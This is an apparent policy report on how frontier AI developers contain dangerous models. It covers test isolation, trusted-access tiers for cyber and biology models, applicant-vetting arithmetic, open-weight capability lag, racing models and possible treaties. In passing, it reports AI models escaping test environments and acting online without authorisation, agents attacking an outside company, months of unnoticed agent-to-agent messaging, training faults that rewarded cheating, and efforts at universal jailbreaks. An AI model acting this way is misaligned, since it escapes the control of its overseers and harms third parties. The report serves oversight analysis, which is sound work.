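Anthropic paused its external cyber tests and some training while it made changes. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep tests off the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, state which targets are allowed, and monitor the model as it runs. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

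These rules may not prevent every failure. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a check for accidental connections would not have helped.

### Safeguards before training or internal use

A stricter system would require safeguards before a developer's staff use a model, or even before training starts. OpenAI's framework already requires them during development, but only for models at the Critical level. Anthropic reportedly held Claude Mythos Preview back from its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick checks. A day is enough to find obvious problems, but probably not behaviour that appears only in long tasks. In the July incidents, each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

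Training is harder to cover because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to forecast its abilities from the planned computing power and from earlier models. If the forecast is too low, dangerous abilities could appear before the matching safeguards exist, and if it is too high, the developer pays for protection it doesn't need. A developer can reduce this problem by testing at intervals during training and pausing if a result is higher than expected.

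Such precautions slow research substantially. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month to fix problems, including faults that rewarded cheating. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and returned them to use only after repairs. Some high-risk environments were still on hold at the end of August, waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. A small laboratory might struggle to afford the staff, and a company that accepts such delays alone may lose ground to rivals. Anthropic says it would welcome a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

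Developers also argue that they need to switch safeguards off to test a model properly. This is a good reason to switch off refusals and the classifiers that block dangerous answers, but it doesn't justify weak isolation or monitoring. Anthropic's testers needed a model that would attack a practice target, but they didn't need it to reach the internet. Anthropic believes the three incidents it disclosed in July would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked all three.

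Everyday work inside the company is harder to isolate than a test because an agent that writes software is much less useful if it can't read the company's code or look things up online. Anthropic uses isolation or blocking classifiers for its most autonomous agents and automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. This compromise is reasonable if the monitors work, but it depends heavily on them, and OpenAI failed to notice months of messages between its agents.

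A rule for internal use would also be harder to enforce than one for release, because outsiders can see when a model goes on sale but not when employees start using it. The developer would have to report that date, and someone would need enough access to check it.

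## Deciding who may use a restricted model

A defender and an attacker can send a model the same request, so a developer that restricts access has to judge the person as well as the request. OpenAI and Anthropic both started programmes to do this in 2026, beginning with cybersecurity.

### How the programmes grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), automated monitors checked that model for suspicious activity and could interfere with legitimate security work. People who verified their identity would face fewer obstacles, and an invited group could request more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organisations, seven of them banks. OpenAI also let the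 US and British governments' AI testing bodies evaluate a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber.

Anthropic itself chose the first partners to receive Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose them by how much harm an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

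Both companies later moved to tiers that people could apply for. In August, OpenAI divided its programme, by then part of an initiative called Daybreak, into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had been complaining that the leading models refused too much of their work. Anthropic opened three tiers in October and moved the Glasswing partners into the most restricted one.

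OpenAI also runs a programme for biology. It launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, for approved companies in the United States in April, and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The table shows all three programmes as of late 2026.

| Programme and tier | Who can get in | What it is for |
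|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised practice attacks and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Practice attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
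| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Defensive work with general-purpose models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | Advanced security research with specially trained models |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | Everyday biology, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | Frontier biology with the newest Rosalind model |

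Even within a tier, the newest model may need its own approval. All Daybreak Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists GPT-6 Cyber as a separate permission. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI offered the model to a limited number of Red customers in November, when it said "thousands" of security professionals were taking part in Daybreak.

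### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations already in Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the two differ in their safeguards.

Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners using Mythos 5. It also planned a separate programme that would give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

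In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions switched to Opus 4.8. Someone drafting contracts may never notice the switch, but a virologist would encounter it constantly, because Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model until it could make the classifiers more precise.

The paired release let far more people use the model's ordinary abilities, but it also made jailbreaks more valuable. To jailbreak Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to get into a partner's account. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5, and a user who gets past its classifiers has the abilities of Mythos 5.

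Anthropic said outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks entirely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them. It therefore began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days.

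A week before the release, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it said that months of improvements had made its safeguards robust enough. Outsiders can't tell from the two announcements what changed that week. The US government soon forced Anthropic to suspend both models, though the company has since restored them.

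### From application to withdrawal

#### Proving identity and purpose

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an administrator applies once for the whole organisation. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI checks the IDs of individual applicants through the company Persona and considers other signals, such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

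An applicant's purpose is harder to prove than their identity. Anthropic requires every applicant to describe their security work, and those seeking Red Team Access must also provide evidence. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, have publicly available information about its services, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's own team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

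The company aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each of those applications with the US government.

Applicants must also state that they have certain security controls. For the two higher tiers, these include background checks, company-controlled devices and a login method that resists phishing. But a signed statement is much weaker than an inspection. Under the US rules for dangerous microbes, the FBI checks each person who will have access. Here, the customer vets its own staff and tells the developer it has done so.

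#### Unlocking abilities

OpenAI's models have two layers of protection against misuse in cyberattacks. Daybreak Blue removes the outer layer, which screens requests, but the model can still refuse because of its training. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trains separate models to refuse less.

Blue and Red differ greatly on the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. An earlier Red model completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals.

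The test measures willingness more than skill. In another OpenAI test, where models had to find and report software flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, perhaps because it wrote shorter reports. So a careless choice of tier could give a customer a riskier model that is no better at the job.

Even at the highest tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service, and it keeps its biology safeguards on for everyone in the cyber programme. Customers need separate approval to use the model in work for their own clients. In a managed service, for example, the client may receive a finished report or a repaired program, but cannot send requests to the model or see its raw answers.

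Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) extends this idea to software products. The company argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer benefits from Mythos 5 without being able to ask it for an attack. This is a sensible way to reach more defenders, but an attacker could still use the scanner to find flaws in somebody else's code, so it has to be confined to code the customer owns.

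#### Logging, review and withdrawal

Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. But organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic retaining their data. Anthropic is then less likely to notice misuse and depends more on having chosen the right customer.

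OpenAI monitors Rosalind Discovery more strictly than Rosalind Research, even though Research includes the more capable model (OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Organisations with access to Research have passed an additional review, and OpenAI appears to accept less monitoring in return for this extra vetting.

The customer also has duties after admission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the contract for a programme that lets customers use the company's general models for more biology work. The customer may use them only for the approved research, must name someone to oversee access, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or an unauthorised user. If someone else makes a claim against OpenAI because the customer's access was used in breach of the terms, the customer normally pays.

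OpenAI and Anthropic can both end a customer's access. OpenAI's contract lets it suspend a customer without a refund and take any other action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion". Anthropic reserves similar discretion to narrow or withdraw access when it sees violations of its policies. US rules on dangerous microbes, by contrast, give a person who loses access 180 days to appeal. Developers need to be able to cut off an attacker within minutes, but they could still offer an appeal afterwards.

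### What the vetted users found

By late May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical severity, according to the company's update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model.

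These totals come from the company that sells the model, but outsiders have checked some of the open-source findings. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model often exaggerated severity. If the 62.4% share holds for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

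Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had repaired 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the unrepaired flaws had been reported only recently, and some repairs may have gone uncounted. Still, several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Giving more people access to a model that finds flaws won't help much if the same volunteers have to repair them.

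European agencies have had similar results with several models, including OpenAI's. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, reviewed 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws from the review and confirmed 95% (OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*). Poland's national response team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, which makes network equipment. MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed.

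It is harder to say how much of this required restricted models. Customers used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, which is quicker to fix than volunteers' code. But Mozilla's results suggest that the restricted model found many flaws that the public one had missed. OpenAI later said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. Some may have been in code written since Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, but the result suggests that a later model can find flaws that an earlier thorough search missed.

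### Ten attackers among 10,000 applicants

Vetting applicants for a restricted model is difficult when attackers are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people apply and ten of them are malicious. If the developer's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones, it will stop nine attackers, let one through, and refuse about 500 honest people.

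| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants (10) | 1 | 9 |
| Honest applicants (9,990) | About 9,490 | About 500 |

Fewer than 2% of the people refused are malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence that someone is an attacker, and one attacker still gets access.

A stricter check might stop 99% of attackers but refuse 20% of honest applicants. The expected number of attackers admitted would fall from 1 to 0.1, but the check would refuse about 1,500 more honest applicants. If each attacker would cause $100 million of damage on average, the stricter check would prevent $90 million of damage, or about $60,000 for each additional honest applicant refused. It is worth having only if those applicants would have used the model to prevent less than $60,000 of damage each, on average. The answer could easily differ between a hospital's security team and a hobbyist, which is a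 good reason to have several tiers with different checks.

Attackers can also try again. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, which is fair to honest people who forgot a document. But if an attacker has a 10% chance of being approved each time and each review is independent, the chance of being approved within seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The real figure should be lower if reviewers recognise people they have refused before, but it could be higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

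Someone who steals an approved user's account avoids the check, and each new user gives thieves another target. OpenAI has therefore required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key since 1 September. Anthropic's limits on the number of users in its higher tiers also help, because they leave fewer accounts to steal. Neither measure stops an approved user who turns malicious, so the developer still needs to monitor how people use the model.

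### Vetting for biological tools and data

Biologists also use specialised AI tools, for example to design proteins. University researchers build many of these tools and may have no staff to vet users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological threats, suggests how these researchers could vet users. The framework, which draws on interviews with more than 20 people (NTI), bases the checks on how dangerous the tool is and what type of access the user wants. It also gives guidance on who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them.

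The type of access matters because a developer can't monitor or cut off someone who has downloaded the tool. A harmless tool needs no identity check, but a hazardous one may need only a basic check for online use and a much closer one for a download.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that vetting is especially important in biology because filters work badly there. A filter can compare a new protein with known toxins, but nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do, so a new threat may look harmless. They propose a three-tier system based on the "know your customer" checks that banks use against money laundering. Their argument is strongest for tools that produce new biological sequences, because a filter can more easily recognise a written request for help with a known pathogen.

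Other researchers would restrict the data that models learn from. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, discusses NTI's framework alongside a proposal in the journal *Science* for Biosecurity Data Levels. These levels would leave most biological data open but restrict new data that could teach a model dangerous abilities. Detailed measurements of how mutations help a virus spread are one example of such data.

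Restrictions on data could limit even open-weight models. For example, researchers were able to retrain the DNA model Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses because they had the data. But the restrictions can cover only new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. Vaccine researchers would also need some of the restricted data, so someone would still have to vet them.

### Who gets left out

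Trusted access gives developers power over other companies' businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the model can find flaws and build products that a firm without it may be unable to match. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks were on both Anthropic's list of launch partners and the list OpenAI published nine days later.

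The developers also have their own interests. Anthropic sells Claude Security, so a firm that makes a rival scanner has to ask a competitor for access to the model. OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity as a whole (OpenAI). This test is reasonable, but it probably favours firms that already have a reputation.

Small and poor institutions may also lack the certificates, equipment or staff that the higher tiers require. All eleven of Anthropic's launch partners were based in the United States. OpenAI's application route for academic laboratories without a company-style contract is still open only to US universities. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Even a hospital that improves its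 security can't change its country's laws.

The developers' best reply is that a staged release protects people who never get access to the model. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, even in countries with no Glasswing partner. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone at once, attackers would have got it at the same time as the people repairing the software. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of widely used software.

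This argument is less convincing for a water company with old equipment and custom software. No partner will scan that software, and the company may install patches from other suppliers late or never. A published patch can even increase the company's risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, no more than about 0.1% of that number.

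Both companies have since widened access and paid for some of it. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing and later added a $35 million fund for open-source security. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services worldwide. OpenAI also gives free use of GPT-Rosalind to some projects on public health and defence against disease (OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*). Ukraine's digital ministry, NATO and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland have received access to OpenAI's cyber models. The developers still choose who receives these subsidies.

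Some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, The Vanguard USA reports. How serious this disadvantage is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones. If they catch up within months, a restriction gives defenders only that much of a head start, and honest applicants lose part of it while they wait for approval.

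Clear rules could make the choice of users fairer. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans managed access for its own AI system and wants responsible users anywhere in the world to be able to use it. It proposes setting clear, objective criteria in advance, and discussed the problem at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with the World Health Organization's African office. Published criteria would let refused applicants see what to change and let outsiders notice if a developer made exceptions for favoured customers. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be the best place for such large security projects.

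## What one developer cannot contain alone

A developer can restrict its own model, but it can't stop other companies from building one with the same abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, but it couldn't control what Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, would train next or whether Z.ai would publish the weights. Holding a model back therefore mostly gains the developer time.

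### How much time restraint buys

Researchers usually measure this time as the lag of open-weight models, which is how long it takes before anyone can download a model as capable as the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of analyses by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated the lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

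For cyberattack, the most detailed public estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

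Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that it was about four months behind the US frontier on cyber tests (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In October, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for the same model.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
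| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 (in Kumari) | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates differ on whether open models are further behind on cyber or on general ability. Epoch's figures suggest the lag is longer on cyber. But CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February 2026 on cyber and one from December 2025 overall, which makes the general lag longer. This evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than four to seven months.

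On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The restriction on Mythos Preview had therefore limited access to that ability for less than five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but it said its findings broadly agreed with CAISI's.

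#### What the lag leaves out

These estimates compare models that outsiders can test. If someone stole a restricted model's weights, the thief's lag would be zero, and the estimates would miss a spy agency that kept its copy to itself. Other closed developers can also catch up faster than open ones. AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability from both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month, although Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits. The estimates may also understate the lag, because a developer's unreleased models may be well ahead of any in the comparison.

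Distillation, or training on a rival's answers, probably already shortens the measured lag, but it works less well for abilities that the rival withholds. The British and US institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it far behind the leading US models at building exploits. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. If that is right, restricting a model also slows anyone trying to copy it, and the lag measured while developers restrict their models would be longer than the lag after a general release.

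Memorised answers can distort the scores too. The security company Irregular examined successful runs from one set of tests and found that code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of them (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)). Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear whether this makes the lag look longer or shorter. AISI warns that its results don't cover abilities other than cyber, and don't show how quickly open models will match the largest recent jumps.

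### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and all of them mean well. Each studies its model and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer releases is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The risk also grows as an ability gets cheaper and more developers can build it. With 30 developers, the risk would be 79%.

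Real developers' errors are correlated, because they use similar tests and hire from the same small pool of specialists. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would be only 5%. Suppose instead there is a 4% chance that a shared flaw in the tests misleads all ten, and each developer otherwise errs alone just often enough to keep its total chance of error at 5%. The chance of at least one release is then about 14%. Correlated mistakes are less dangerous here, because the first publication of the weights causes most of the harm and nine more add little.

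Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nine of them each have a 1% chance of error and the tenth has a 30% chance, the chance of a release is 36%. Perfect judgement at the nine careful developers would lower it only to 30%.

Bostrom and his co-authors advise anyone in this position to give weight to what the others decided. A developer that knows nine competent rivals examined similar models and held back has good evidence that its optimism is mistaken. But their restraint also gives it a better commercial opportunity, because nobody else is selling a similar model.

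The calculation assumes that the release is dangerous. Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced cyber tools too, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. If Z.ai is right, one company's ability to act alone is a benefit, because it stops nine overcautious rivals from withholding something useful.

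### Racing

Competition can make developers careless even when they judge the danger correctly. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this as a race between several teams to build a powerful AI system. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system turns out safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins.

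A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth almost *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to:

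*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can choose 0.6. A smaller lead lowers the level it can choose, so an open-weight rival four months behind reduces safety more than one ten months behind.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The second result weakens the case for having developers publish more test results. However, the model assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release many AI systems, can make money from second place, and may lose customers or face regulators after an accident. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what makes racing worse than for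 predicting how much risk a company will take, though Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause suggests the pressure to race is real.

### What defenders can do with a few months

A delay of four to seven months may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. Firefox is the best example. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after averaging about 30 a month over the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). The restricted model accounts for only part of this change, which Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering their results.

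But attackers can also learn from published patches. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Open-weight models can now do some of this. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox patches into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the patches in its code but had not yet sent them to users.

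The speed of installation therefore matters as much as the length of the delay. Suppose 20% of the systems that are still vulnerable install a repair each month. After four months 41% are still vulnerable, and after seven months 21%. If only 5% install it each month, 81% are still vulnerable after four months and 70% after seven. The three extra months reduce the number of vulnerable systems by about half in the first case, but by only about 14% in the second.

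Some people would rather give defenders open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is stronger for a technology company with its own security engineers than for a hospital with few.

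A few months would probably help less in biology, because governments can't immunise a population the way Mozilla can patch a browser. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Governments could still use the time to stockpile protective equipment or tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

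### Leading by example

Restraint by a leading company might also persuade others to follow, and there is some evidence of this. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

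But Z.ai copied the delay more than the restriction. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts its temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai can verify people who use its own service, but not people who run a downloaded copy. When Irregular tested the official download on 13 attack scenarios, the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. Two weeks is also far too short for maintainers to fix the vulnerabilities such a model can find.

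### Agreeing on common rules

An agreement can reduce the number of developers who act alone. In the earlier example with ten developers, suppose eight agree that none of them will release a model without the consent of the other seven. All eight would almost never independently make the same mistake, so the remaining risk comes from the two outsiders. The chance of a dangerous release falls from 40% to about 10%.

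But vetoes can also block safe models. If each of the eight has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, together they will block about 34% of safe models. A majority vote would avoid most of these errors while still overruling a single optimist.

Competition law may prevent such a deal. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who jointly decide when to release products could look like a cartel limiting supply. Safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to keep buildings safe.

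European law is also strict about agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers would be agreeing to do more for safety instead of less, which should help their case, but they would still be limiting technical development together.

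The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing information about attacks or developing common tests is fairly safe, especially if each company still makes its own release decisions. Agreeing on release dates or a cap on training would be much riskier. Governments can remove some of this risk. The US Defense Production Act, for example, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for certain voluntary agreements made under government supervision. If a law required the safeguards, the companies would have less to agree on among themselves.

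Even a lawful agreement gives each member a reason to cheat, since a company that secretly keeps training gains most when its rivals stop. The agreement also does not restrain companies that never joined, so one among American developers would not have delayed GLM-5.3.

### Governments face the same problem

A national authority can bind every developer in its country but has little power over developers abroad. If the United States had required all American companies to restrict models as capable as Mythos Preview, people could still have downloaded GLM-5.3 in August. According to The Next Web, the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open-source ones.

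Governments, unlike companies, can restrict exports of advanced chips, which may put foreign developers further behind. But these restrictions also affect the race, and the targeted country may respond by investing more in its own chips.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The September announcements did not limit what either country's developers may train or release, or provide for inspections.

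The incident channel could still be useful. Suppose OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese power company in July instead of Hugging Face. In the four days it took OpenAI to trace the attack to its agents, Chinese officials might have prepared a response to what looked like an American attack.

#### What inspectors would have to check

A treaty that limited dangerous models would need a way to detect secret training. Chips are the easiest place to start, because large training runs need thousands of them and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the records. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that a country couldn't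 hide a data centre full of undeclared chips.

Inspectors who counted only the largest training runs would miss some dangerous models. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its cyber abilities from further training on longer and more varied tasks (CNA). Inspectors would therefore have to keep following a model after its initial training, when training needs less computing power and is easier to hide.

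They would also have to check that developers kept the weights secure. Inventories like the IAEA's would not reveal a copied file. Inspectors could examine a developer's security instead, but neither government is likely to want the other's experts inspecting the computers that hold its best models.

A narrower agreement might cover only the publication of weights for models above a shared threshold of cyber capability. Both countries have an interest in keeping such models from criminals, and a violation would be obvious as soon as someone published the weights. By then no one could recall the copies, so each country would need to test models before publication and convince the other that its tests were honest. The two governments could begin by running a common set of tests on models that are already public and comparing their results.

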